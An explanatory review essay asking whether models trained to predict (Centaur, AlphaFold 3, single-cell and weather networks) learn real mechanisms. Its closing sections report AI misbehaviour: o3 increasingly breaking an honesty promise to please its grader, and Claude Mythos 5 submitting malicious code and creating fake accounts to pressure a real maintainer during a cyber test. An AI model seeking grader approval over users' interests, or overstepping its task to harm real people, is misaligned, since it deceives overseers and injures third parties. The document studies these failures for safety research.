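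Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, separated these possibilities more carefully. They trained fourteen smaller models, with between 135 million and 14 billion weights, on Psych-101 and tested them on altered transcripts from about thirty experiments. In the most informative condition, they kept the layout and the participant's choices but replaced the details of the feedback and what the participant saw with generic text. This destroyed about 76% of the information the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance. It should have done little harm if the models needed only the layout and the past choices.

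That is strong evidence that choice history doesn't explain everything, at least for these smaller models. But the 76% figure may be too high. A model that only lacks information should fall to chance, not below it, so the unfamiliar wording probably misled the models as well. Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of the trials in two experiments. The predictions stayed much the same where the trials were independent and changed where each trial depended on earlier answers, as they should.

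### Predicting a choice and making one

In all these tests, the model predicted one choice at a time and received the participant's real choice before predicting the next. Suppose a participant makes 100 choices between two slot machines and switches once, shortly after the better machine becomes the worse one. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the last choice gets 98 of the remaining 99 right. But if the same rule plays the game by itself, it never switches.

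Namazova and colleagues used a game of this kind to test Centaur, which was made by fine-tuning Llama. One machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the chances swapped after 50 trials. Centaur predicted a simulated player's choices better than Llama did. But when each model played alone, Centaur's play was less lifelike than Llama's. It adapted less well to the swap, and in some runs it stayed with the first machine throughout.

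They found a similar gap in the horizon task, which Psych-101 includes. The experimenter dictates participants' first four choices, and participants then have either one free choice or six. People with six free choices are more likely to try the machine they know less about, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model did, but it did not show this effect when it played alone.

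Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task alone. They reported that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points against 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams compared different statistics, and a model can match people's average earnings without matching how their choices change during a game. Psychologists designed the task to measure the effect that Namazova and colleagues looked for, so the absence of that effect matters more than the similar earnings.

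In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101, participants must discover a sorting rule and notice when it changes. Centaur kept applying old rules and lost track of correct ones far more often than people do.

Other critics checked whether Centaur has human limitations. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) reports "wildly implausible behaviour" when Centaur was given absurd instructions or the experiments were changed in simple ways. According to Science (2025), critics objected that it could recall more digits and react faster than people can. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested several models, including Centaur, on reworded moral scenarios. The models' answers did not consistently follow the changes in people's answers, although Centaur's correlated better with them than those of two older OpenAI models.

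### The logic of a match

Two years before Centaur appeared, Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, analysed how researchers argue from such results. They found that many papers invite this inference:

1. If a model matches human behaviour or brain data, it does what people do.
2. This model matches the data.
3. Therefore it does what people do.

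The steps are valid, but Guest and Martin reject the first premise. They think the defensible premise is the reverse: if a model does what people do, it will match the data. That premise doesn't let us conclude from a match that the model does what people do, just as "if it rained, the street is wet" doesn't let us conclude from a wet street that it rained. Inferring the "if" part from the "then" part is a fallacy called affirming the consequent. But if a model fails to match the data, the premise does let us conclude that it doesn't do what people do.

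They illustrate this with two clocks that have identical faces, one driven by clockwork and the other by a microchip. Both tell the time, but you can't learn how the clockwork one works by opening the one with the microchip.

Centaur's match with human choices barely raises the probability that it has a human-like mechanism. A network trained on ten million human choices would probably match them whether or not it works as people do, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Da Pelo and colleagues found that general language models came close to Centaur's fit on the two-step task when given a description of how the task's rewards might behave, but no fine-tuning. Their comparison is rough because it covered 300 decisions per model and they estimated the probabilities by sampling answers repeatedly.

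Guest and Martin complain that researchers accept a model's successes but explain away its failures. For example, tiny changes to a photograph of a panda can make an image-recognition network label it a gibbon. Researchers then tend to say that the network needs different training, not that it is a bad model of human vision. The astronomers faced a similar choice between adding a planet and giving up Newton's law. Retraining is sometimes the right answer, but the retrained network is a new model and needs its own tests.

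How much a failure counts against a model also depends on what its developers claim about it. Centaur's recall of long digit strings is strong evidence that its memory does not work like human memory, but much weaker evidence about how it weighs rewards.

### A model without stated parts

In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur could not be a theory of the mind even if it matched people perfectly, because it proposes no mechanisms. They contrast it with ACT-R and Soar, two long-standing computer models of the mind built from stated parts such as memory stores and rules for learning. Both rule out some behaviour, such as memories that become easier to recall as time passes, or better memory for longer lists. The method behind Centaur would fit such data as readily as real human data, so there was little chance that it would fail to fit the human data.

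Orr and colleagues object that the same training on other choices would have produced a model of those choices instead. Binz and colleagues found that, in economic games, Centaur predicted other people's moves with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%, much as human participants do. This result does not settle the objection, because Centaur had already been trained on human choices.

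Binz conceded to The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet offer a new theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box". He hopes it will serve as a benchmark for new theories.

Da Pelo and colleagues tried to judge the mechanism directly. They listed what people need for the two-step task, including learning from each outcome, a limited memory, and a way to work out a spaceship's value from where it usually flies. They credited Centaur with none of these three, only with keeping information available between the first choice and the reward. They are right about the memory limit, but their other two verdicts are doubtful. Centaur's weights stay fixed during a session, but its activations change as the transcript grows and could carry what it has learned. Da Pelo and colleagues also inferred from how a transformer computes its output that Centaur does not plan with flight probabilities.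 But the Manhattan network was also a transformer, and Beckmann and colleagues found a street map in it only by examining its activations.

### How predictable people are

A match can still be useful without any claim about mechanism. People are partly random, so even a perfect theory could not predict every choice. The best score this randomness allows is called the noise ceiling. Suppose people press J 70% of the time and nothing in the record indicates when they will. The best possible prediction is 70% for J on every trial, which gives an average score of 0.61, where lower is better. A theory that scores 0.65 can improve only a little before it reaches that limit.

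Nobody knows the true ceiling for most experiments, but a flexible model trained on a lot of data can help estimate it. Oh and Gobet recommend this use. Eight of their models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, scored between 0.509 and 0.537 on new participants. Centaur, which they retrained for comparison, scored 0.524. Each doubling of the training data brought a smaller gain than the last. When extra weights and extra data both stop helping, the models may be close to the ceiling.

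Such a score shows only that behaviour is at least this predictable. All these models learned from the same transcripts by the same method, and Oh and Gobet acknowledge that a different method might learn more from them. The estimate also does not apply to new kinds of experiment. On 18 of those, the same eight models scored from 0.79 to 1.03, and only three of all fourteen models beat the best model that had not been fine-tuned.

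Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, report a better result for Centaur itself. They collected a larger set of experiments, Psych-201, with 208,000 participants. On tasks new to Centaur, its predictions improved on those of the original Llama by an average of 0.28 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.10. So Centaur's training taught it something general about human choices, though this result does not show what it learned.

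Binz and colleagues showed in 2025 how a theorist might use a good predictor such as Centaur. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. The researchers turned this rule into a formal model and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but the rule did not. In those cases, people chose the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new rule that combined the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

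For this purpose, Centaur only has to identify predictable choices that the theory fails to predict. How it arrives at its predictions doesn't matter. The new rule has stated parts, so psychologists can test it separately. They should use new participants, because Binz and colleagues revised the rule after looking at the choices of the current ones.

### Tests that could separate mechanism from fit

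Human errors distinguish a human-like mechanism from a merely well-fitted one better than correct answers do, because any competent system gives correct answers. In support of this, the 2026 study by Binz and colleagues found that language models predicted people's behaviour slightly worse after developers trained them further to follow instructions or reason correctly.

The two-step task offers a sharper test. Suppose a ship makes a rare flight to the other planet and the participant finds treasure there. A participant who repeats what worked will choose the same ship again, while one who plans will switch, because the other ship usually flies to that planet. People do some of both, and Da Pelo and colleagues cite evidence that they plan less when they have to hold other information in memory. Centaur has no comparable memory limit. Researchers could give people a new kind of distraction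 that is absent from the training data and see whether Centaur's choices, when it plays alone, shift in the same way as people's.

A mismatch could still come from the transcripts. Many of the original participants saw pictures or worked against a clock, while Centaur received text. Orr and colleagues point out that Centaur's developers had not given people the text versions. Testing people on them would show whether the change of format alone affects their behaviour.

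Researchers can also intervene inside Centaur. If they find activations that seem to encode how valuable each planet is, they can overwrite them and check whether Centaur's choice of ship changes as it should if Centaur plans. A positive result would be good evidence that Centaur plans, but it would not show that people plan the same way. Serre and Pavlick (2025), in *From Prediction to Understanding*, suggest treating any mechanism found in such a network as a hypothesis about the brain and testing it in experiments on people.

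## Scientific models in use, from proteins to weather

Centaur's critics had no agreed theory of the mind to check it against, but chemists and meteorologists can check their models against physics. They can construct a case in which the physically correct answer differs from the one expected from patterns in the training data, then see which one a network predicts. Researchers have done this with networks that drug developers and weather forecasters already use.

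### Proteins that should no longer bind

Many drugs work by binding to a pocket on a protein. Co-folding models predict the protein's shape and the position of a small molecule on it together. In a standard test, the best-known model, AlphaFold 3, places about 81% of molecules within 2 ångströms (0.2 billionths of a metre) of the correct position, compared with 38% for the best earlier method.

A network could reach this accuracy by learning why molecules bind, or by recognising which kinds of protein bind what. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill tested which was happening in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025) by altering the pocket of CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. ATP has a negative charge, and positively charged amino acids in the pocket hold it in place. They made three versions of the protein,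 each with different replacements for the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, and gave each version to AlphaFold 3 and three similar networks. They also ran physics simulations to estimate how often ATP would be in the pocket.

| New amino acids | ATP in the pocket, by simulation | What the networks predicted |
|---|---|---|
| None (natural protein) | 61% | All four put ATP in the pocket |
| The smallest one everywhere, which strips the pocket | 42% | All four left it there |
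| A bulky, oily one everywhere, which fills the pocket | 0% | Two left it inside, two moved it but kept it near |
| Ones of opposite size and polarity | 0% | They left it there with little change |

The stripped pocket is weaker evidence than the other two changes, because ATP can still bind to the protein's backbone, so a network that leaves it in place may be right. The other two changes leave no room for ATP, and several of the predictions had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. Three of the four networks made the same mistake with MEK1, a protein that was not in their training data, so they had not just memorised one well-known example.

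Masters and colleagues then altered the pockets of 285 proteins and tested AlphaFold 3 on them. For the natural proteins, 78% of its high-confidence predictions were correct. After the changes, 42 to 52% still showed the molecule in its old position. Some of those molecules might in fact still bind, since the published simulations cover only CDK2 and one other protein.

That other protein binds glucose, and Masters and colleagues made the glucose steadily harder to bind by adding methyl groups. One network, Chai-1, moved the glucose away after the first addition. Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response, but in their own simulation the glucose was bound 81% of the time after the first addition and only 6% after the second. Chai-1 therefore moved the glucose too early, while the other networks moved it too late.

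The networks' input is the likely cause. Besides the protein's own sequence, most co-folding models receive the sequences of related natural proteins and the known structures of similar ones. Changing 11 amino acids hardly affects which relatives a database search finds, so most of the input stays the same. Relatives are a good guide for natural proteins, because they usually bind the same molecule in the same place, but they mislead when someone has changed only the pocket. *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold* (2026) reports a similar failure in predicting the shape of the protein itself.

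### Switching genes on and off

Biologists would like to predict what happens in a cell when they switch a gene on or off, without running the experiment. Researchers have built several single-cell foundation models for this purpose. They train the models on measurements of gene activity in millions of cells, then fine-tune them on a much smaller number of experiments.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five of these models and two other networks with deliberately simple rules. Their first test used cells in which experimenters had switched on 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes. The networks trained on all the single genes and half the pairs, then predicted the results for the other 62 pairs. One of the simple rules just adds up the separate effects:

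activity with A and B on = activity with A on + activity with B on − normal activity

The activities are on a logarithmic scale. If a gene's activity is normally 5, rises to 6 when A is on and to 5.5 when B is on, the rule predicts 6.5 when both are on. Every network's error was substantially larger than the rule's.

The rule can't predict interactions, where the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. Interactions made up about 4% of the outcomes, and a network that had learned how genes regulate one another should have had an advantage in predicting them. But none of the networks was better at finding interactions than a rule that always predicts no change. They rarely predicted a combined effect larger than the sum, and were seldom correct when they did.

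In the second test, the networks had to predict the effect of turning down single genes that were missing from their training experiments. None was consistently more accurate than the average result of those experiments. Only a linear model that used similar experiments from another dataset consistently beat all the other methods. Pretraining on undisturbed cells helped very little, which fits the causal hierarchy theorem.

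*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites a study of attention in single-cell models that suggests why. The attention patterns reflected which genes tend to be active in the same cells, known as co-expression, rather than which genes control one another. If gene A switches on both B and C, the activity of B and C rises and falls together. A network can then predict either from the other, even though switching off B does nothing to C.

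Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the models' developers to check their code. The developers of one network, CPA, sent a correction, but it made the results worse, so the paper reports the original results. A better objection is that the test covered only four datasets, all from cancer cells, and the developers of one foundation model had deliberately left cancer cells out of its training. But *Systema* (2025) found simple averages about as good as three established methods on ten datasets. Wong, Hill and Moccia also found a simple rule that beat the best networks, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (2025).

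Despite these results, large networks may still succeed at this task. *Explicit Mechanistic Operators in Predictive Virtual Cells* (2026) concludes only that size and pretraining were not enough on the tasks tested. Another 2026 review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, notes that foundation models do better on some newer measures and considers the question open. But the choice of measure can't fully explain the networks' poor performance, because Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues got the same overall result when they scored only the genes that changed most.

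### Disturbing the weather

Weather networks have a much better record. Most learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, usually using data from 1979 onward. They take the present state of the atmosphere, predict its state some hours later, and repeat the step to forecast further ahead.

*Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) reports an early test of whether a neural network for weather prediction had learned any physics. The researchers gave Pangu-Weather a season's average weather, which is smoother than any real day in its training data, and added a disturbance in one place. They expected the network to spread the effect across the whole world at once, which nothing in its training prevented.

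Instead, the disturbances spread much as they do in nature. In one test, Hakim and Masanam added an area of low pressure several kilometres above the Pacific without the winds that normally circle one. After an hour, air was flowing into the low at about 5 metres per second. Over the next five hours, the flow turned to the right until it ran around the low, as the earth's rotation requires. When they repeated the test on the equator, one faint signal travelled at the speed of sound. In another test, low-pressure areas over the tropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they started deep enough, and a deep one died away when the air contained no moisture.

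This is good evidence that Pangu-Weather had learned more than a catalogue of past weather maps. But Hakim and Masanam judged the results against published research and did not run the same disturbances through a physics-based model. Also, only the starting conditions in the tests were new, since the training data contained plenty of hurricanes.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

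In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) made the outcome unfamiliar as well. They trained versions of the FourCastNet network on data without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, then tested them on 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest. For comparison, they trained other versions on data that kept the strong cyclones but left out the same number of examples, chosen at random.

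All the versions forecast ordinary weather, weak cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about equally well. But the versions trained without strong cyclones greatly underestimated how strong the storms would become. The pressure in a Category 5 storm fell below 970 hectopascals, while in their forecasts it barely fell below 980. If a storm was already stronger than anything in the training data when the forecast began, these versions predicted that it would weaken.

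FourCastNet could apply what it had learned about strong cyclones in one ocean to another, but it could not extrapolate from weaker cyclones to stronger ones. When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from only one ocean in the training data, the network forecast strong cyclones there much better than when they were removed everywhere, because it had learned from those in other oceans. Strong winter storms outside the tropics did not help, although their pressure is just as low. Those storms draw their energy from temperature contrasts, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing moisture.

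The same distinction may explain a successful forecast for Dubai in April 2024, when 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours. Two networks predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, although the highest total for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that the training data contained similar storms with at least as much rain elsewhere in the northern hemisphere. They found no evidence that the networks had extrapolated from weaker storms.

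Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, looked for the same weakness on a much larger scale. They collected almost 250,000 cases from 2020 in which some place was hotter, colder or windier than at any time in that calendar month from 1979 to 2017. The networks mostly beat the leading physics-based model across all the year's weather, but the physics-based model was more accurate on the records at nearly every forecast length. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts were being held near the old record.

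Google DeepMind disputes the view that machine learning does badly on extreme weather. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes its cyclone network, whose five-day forecasts of a storm's position are off by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the leading physics-based system. Earlier networks predicted wind speeds badly, but this one predicts them better than a specialised regional model. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center already use it.

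The network learned from records of nearly 5,000 real cyclones as well as from global weather data, so its training data included many very strong storms. These results show that better data can correct a tendency to underestimate strong storms, but they don't show what the network would do with a storm stronger than any in that data.

### When less physics gives better forecasts

Inside a tropical cyclone, wind and pressure must balance in a particular way. Sun and colleagues found in 2025 that FourCastNet's storms broke this balance within about 200 kilometres of the centre. The version trained on the full data broke it as badly as the version trained without strong cyclones, even though the former forecast the storms' strength far better. A network can therefore predict an outcome correctly without reproducing the physical relations behind it.

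Newer networks do better on a related test. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examines FGN, another Google DeepMind network. Its training scored each variable at each place separately, yet wind and pressure in the storms it predicted varied together much as they do in the reference data, apart from an overall bias in strength. FGN predicted the paths of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 more accurately than the leading physics-based system, but it still underestimated their peak winds.

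More realistic physics can even make forecasts worse. In the real atmosphere, very small disturbances grow fast and then affect larger ones, which limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. This is the butterfly effect in its strict sense. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) found that weather networks lack it. They also trained networks to run backwards. One network made useful forecasts up to 9.1 days ahead, and its reversed counterpart could work out the weather up to 6.5 days earlier. Physical equations fail badly when run backwards, because friction and mixing erase information about earlier conditions.

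Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out small, fast motions. The networks can learn the average effect of those motions on the large-scale weather without the errors that the motions amplify. The version of Pangu-Weather that steps forward 24 hours at a time gives useful forecasts for 9.3 days. In the version with one-hour steps, small disturbances grow much more realistically, but its forecasts are useful for only 2 days. Some of that loss may come from errors that build up over 24 times as many steps. But the same pattern appeared in a simplified mathematical atmosphere, where networks trained on complete data forecast about seven times worse.

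Liu and colleagues' Keplerian network was another case in which the less faithful mechanism predicted better. Physicists also make models less faithful on purpose. Many physics-based weather models leave out sound waves, which take a lot of computing time to simulate and hardly affect the weather. Hassanzadeh and colleagues point out that the small motions missing from the networks' data matter much more than sound waves do, especially for predicting the climate over decades.

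### Interpreting the model or the world

Posner and colleagues doubt that researchers can learn about nature by looking inside a network that predicts it well. They argue that interpretability research is about "interpreting the *model*, not the *world*", and that networks often predict well without having learned the mechanism researchers hope to find.

The first part of their argument is right. A complete account of AlphaFold 3 might show how heavily it relies on related proteins. Chemists would want to know that before trusting the model with a mutated protein, but they would learn nothing about electric charges from it. Posner and colleagues mention a more encouraging example, ESM-2, a language model for proteins in which researchers found features that correspond to binding sites. But biologists could recognise those features because they already knew about binding sites. An unfamiliar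 feature could be a discovery or a quirk of the network, and researchers would need to experiment on real proteins to find out which. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald's unfamiliar features in Walrus raise the same problem.

Scientists can still learn something about the world from a network, sometimes without looking inside it. Google DeepMind's cyclone network predicts wind speeds from data on a grid with cells about 28 kilometres wide, which forecasters had thought too coarse for this. Whatever mechanism the network uses, its success shows that such data contain more information about a storm's strength than forecasters had realised.

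The second part of the argument is less well supported. Posner and colleagues rely partly on Vafa and colleagues' orbit network, but researchers still dispute what that network had learned. As a remedy, Posner's group proposes building networks out of reusable mechanisms, each made up of entities and a rule for how they change. This would make a network's assumptions easier to find and test, but it would not make them true. Physicists reused caloric to explain expansion, melting and sound, even though it does not exist.

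### When prediction is enough

A user can often ignore the mechanism if new cases resemble the old ones and mistakes are soon discovered. The search for new drugs can meet both conditions. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) cites studies in which chemists looked for molecules that bind to a protein, using either a structure predicted by AlphaFold 2 or one determined by experiment. They found similar numbers of molecules, of similar quality, with both kinds of structure. Chemists test the candidates in the laboratory, so a wrong prediction usually results in one failed test.

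Hurricane forecasters learn within days whether a forecast was right, and they average several models that make different mistakes. Alet and colleagues calculate that adding their network to the usual average would improve forecasts of a storm's path by 28% and of its strength by 6%. At longer range, the usual average predicts strength better than the network alone, so the physics-based models still contribute something the network lacks.

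Serre and Pavlick list medical uses for which they think accurate prediction is what matters, including detecting early signs of depression and adapting brain stimulation to a patient with Parkinson's disease. An early sign only has to be reliable, whatever causes it, but stimulation changes the brain activity that the network is predicting. A network trained only on undisturbed brains could therefore go wrong in the same way as the single-cell models.

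The mechanism matters more when conditions change, especially when the user changes them. A chemist may need a drug that still works after a mutation alters its target, and an engineer may need to know how bad a storm could get. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) slightly altered the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona in a weather model and got a storm that followed a path like Hurricane Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. Nobody can check such a storm against observations, so its value for planning depends on whether the model's physics is right.

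Data from the new conditions can sometimes make up for a missing mechanism. Training on cyclones in one ocean helped FourCastNet forecast those in another, and data from experiments on genes improved predictions where data from millions of undisturbed cells had not. No such observations exist for storms stronger than any on record. Sun and colleagues suggested in 2025 that physics-based models could simulate these storms to provide extra training data. The network's forecasts would then depend on the physics in those models.

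## Safety tests and what drives good behaviour

Chemists changed a protein's pocket until ATP no longer fitted, to find out what AlphaFold 3's predictions depended on. Developers who test a language model's safety have a similar problem, because a test shows what the model does, for example whether it admits a mistake, but not what produced that behaviour.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known cases of right outputs for the wrong reasons. Developers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, but it learned to run to the right. Another network seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays, but had learned to recognise which hospital took them.

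### Three assistants that admit a mistake

Suppose developers train an AI assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A user then asks the assistant for a program that adds up invoices. The program gets some totals wrong, an error message appears, and the assistant admits the problem. At least three mechanisms could produce that admission:

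- A user-serving assistant admits the problem because the user wants to know whether the totals are right.
- A grade-seeking assistant admits it because it expects the grader to reward honesty.
- A cue-following assistant admits it because admissions usually followed error messages in its training.

The table shows what each would report in three situations.

| Situation | User-serving | Grade-seeking | Cue-following |
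|---|---|---|---|
| Error message, grader rewards honesty | Admits the problem | Admits the problem | Admits the problem |
| Error message, grader rewards only finished tasks | Admits the problem | Claims success | Admits the problem |
| Wrong totals but no error message, grader rewards honesty | Admits the problem | Admits the problem | Claims success |

An ordinary safety test resembles the first situation, where the likelihood ratio between any two of the assistants is 1. A tester needs both of the other situations to identify the user-serving assistant.

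Grade-seeking does no harm while a grader is present and rewards the right things. Højmark and colleagues expect it to cause trouble when the grader is absent or makes mistakes. They add that a grade-seeking model may score well on safety tests, because tests also have graders. If the model fails a test and developers train it on that failure, it may learn only what graders want in that situation.

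### Teaching a model what its grader wants

The simplest experiment would be to state in the prompt that the grader and the user want different things. But capable models often recognise this as a test. Højmark and colleagues show a transcript in which a model sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

The researchers therefore gave models the information through fine-tuning. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, set in a fictional world. In one world, OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks, while users prefer single ones. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never how AI models respond, so a model could not just imitate a response it had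 read about.

An earlier version of the method, which described only one party's preference at a time, failed because a model that learns its grader likes double quotation marks may infer that users like them too, and write them to please the users. Describing conflicting preferences removes the ambiguity about whom the model is trying to please.

The measure is the difference between the two copies:

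gap = logit(rate when the grader wants the behaviour and the other party doesn't) − logit(rate when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't)

Here logit(p) is the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which lets researchers compare changes in rare and common behaviours. A grade-seeking model has a positive gap, and a model that serves the other party has a negative one. If a model responds only to cues in the task, its gap should be near zero.

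Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. In one experiment, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could only complete a coding task by being dishonest. The table shows how often it broke its promise.

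| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership prefers honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership prefers completion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The later version's odds of breaking its promise were 68 times higher when the documents described a grader that rewards completion than in the other condition. The earlier version's odds were only about twice as high. If the later version had been following its developers' wishes, it would have broken the promise more often in the other condition.

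To check whether the later version was simply better at absorbing documents, the researchers compared preferences about coding style across 14 sets of tasks. As training went on, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, leadership and a fictional EU law. When the documents set those other parties against one another, its choices changed comparatively little. Better absorption should have affected its choices in both kinds of conflict.

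Fine-tuning on the documents had side effects. Both copies of the earlier version broke their promises much less often afterwards, perhaps because the documents drew attention to honesty. The training run included no safety training, so the o3 that OpenAI released may have behaved differently. The method doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else.

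vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a small project for a course, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces grade-seeking.

Some evidence also comes from inside a model. Højmark and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic researchers found activations that represent the grader in the company's model Claude Fable 5. When the researchers pushed the model's activations away from that representation, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training, so the model was using the representation.

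### Which traits training spreads

Two reports from November 2026 use equations from evolutionary biology to explain why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) considers a behaviour that appears in a share π of a model's attempts. If L is the logit of π, then

rate of change of L ≈ 2κη × g × π × (1 − π)

where g measures how much more reward the behaviour earns than the alternatives, in standard deviations, and κη is a constant for the training method. A behaviour that appears in 1% of attempts needs about nine times the advantage of one that appears in 10% for L to rise as fast. The report found that both the starting share and the advantage were needed to predict well how safety-related behaviours would change.

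Suppose a model tries to do what the user wants in some attempts and to get a high grade in others. If the grader always rewards what users want, g is 0 and training favours neither. If the grader sometimes rewards a false claim of success, training favours grade-seeking, which becomes more common.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which divides the change in a trait's average level into two parts. In simplified form,

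change in average trait = selection + transmission

Selection depends on the covariance between the trait and reward, which is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to get more reward. Transmission covers changes in the trait itself. In one experiment, the traits were features that a sparse autoencoder found in a network's twelfth layer. To remove transmission, the researchers trained only later layers, using school mathematics problems. The sign of a feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether the feature rose or fell, although the size of the change varied.

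Selection favours a trait that occurs together with reward, even if the trait does not help to earn it. The caloric theory similarly gained credit from the correct claim that sound vibrations are adiabatic.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait spread. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

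For example, if 1,000 training steps cover 10 kinds of task equally, a trick that works on only one kind gets 100 steps of practice. With 100 kinds, it gets 10 steps. But a strategy of working out what the grader rewards can benefit from all 1,000 steps in either case. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, led to the same hypothesis. In it, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if training was varied enough.

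Serving the user and seeking high grades both work across many kinds of task, so varied training should work against the cue-following assistant. Which of the other two it produces depends on how common each strategy is at the start and how often the grader rewards something users don't want. Adding more kinds of task is the standard remedy for shortcuts, but Højmark and colleagues warn that it may not remove grade-seeking, which works across tasks too.

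### Looking for an unknown objective

The contrastive experiment works only if researchers already suspect a particular motive. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues studied the harder case, in which investigators don't know what to look for. They trained a language model on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of those flaws. The model also exploited flaws it had only read about. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it had learned would score well with reward models.

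Four teams then investigated the model without being told the objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, examined the model's activations with sparse autoencoders and tried to provoke revealing answers. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the objective.

This suggests that evidence beyond ordinary behaviour was decisive, though only one team had to work without it. The task may also have been easier than a real investigation, because the training data contained documents describing the flaws. If an objective arose by accident during reinforcement learning, there might be no such documents.

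### Replaying an incident

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the task, which was to retrieve a piece of protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

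During that run, the model called the people it was targeting "personas". Perhaps it had mistaken the maintainer for a character in the exercise and would have stopped if it had known he or she was a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this explanation by replaying the incident without internet access.

On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

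If a mistake had caused the attack, attacks should have become rarer as the evidence accumulated. After about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

The instruction strongly affected the model's actions, but the researchers detected no effect from the facts about the maintainer. The model's answers, like a probe's readings, show only that the information was available to the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they had too little information about the training to test this.

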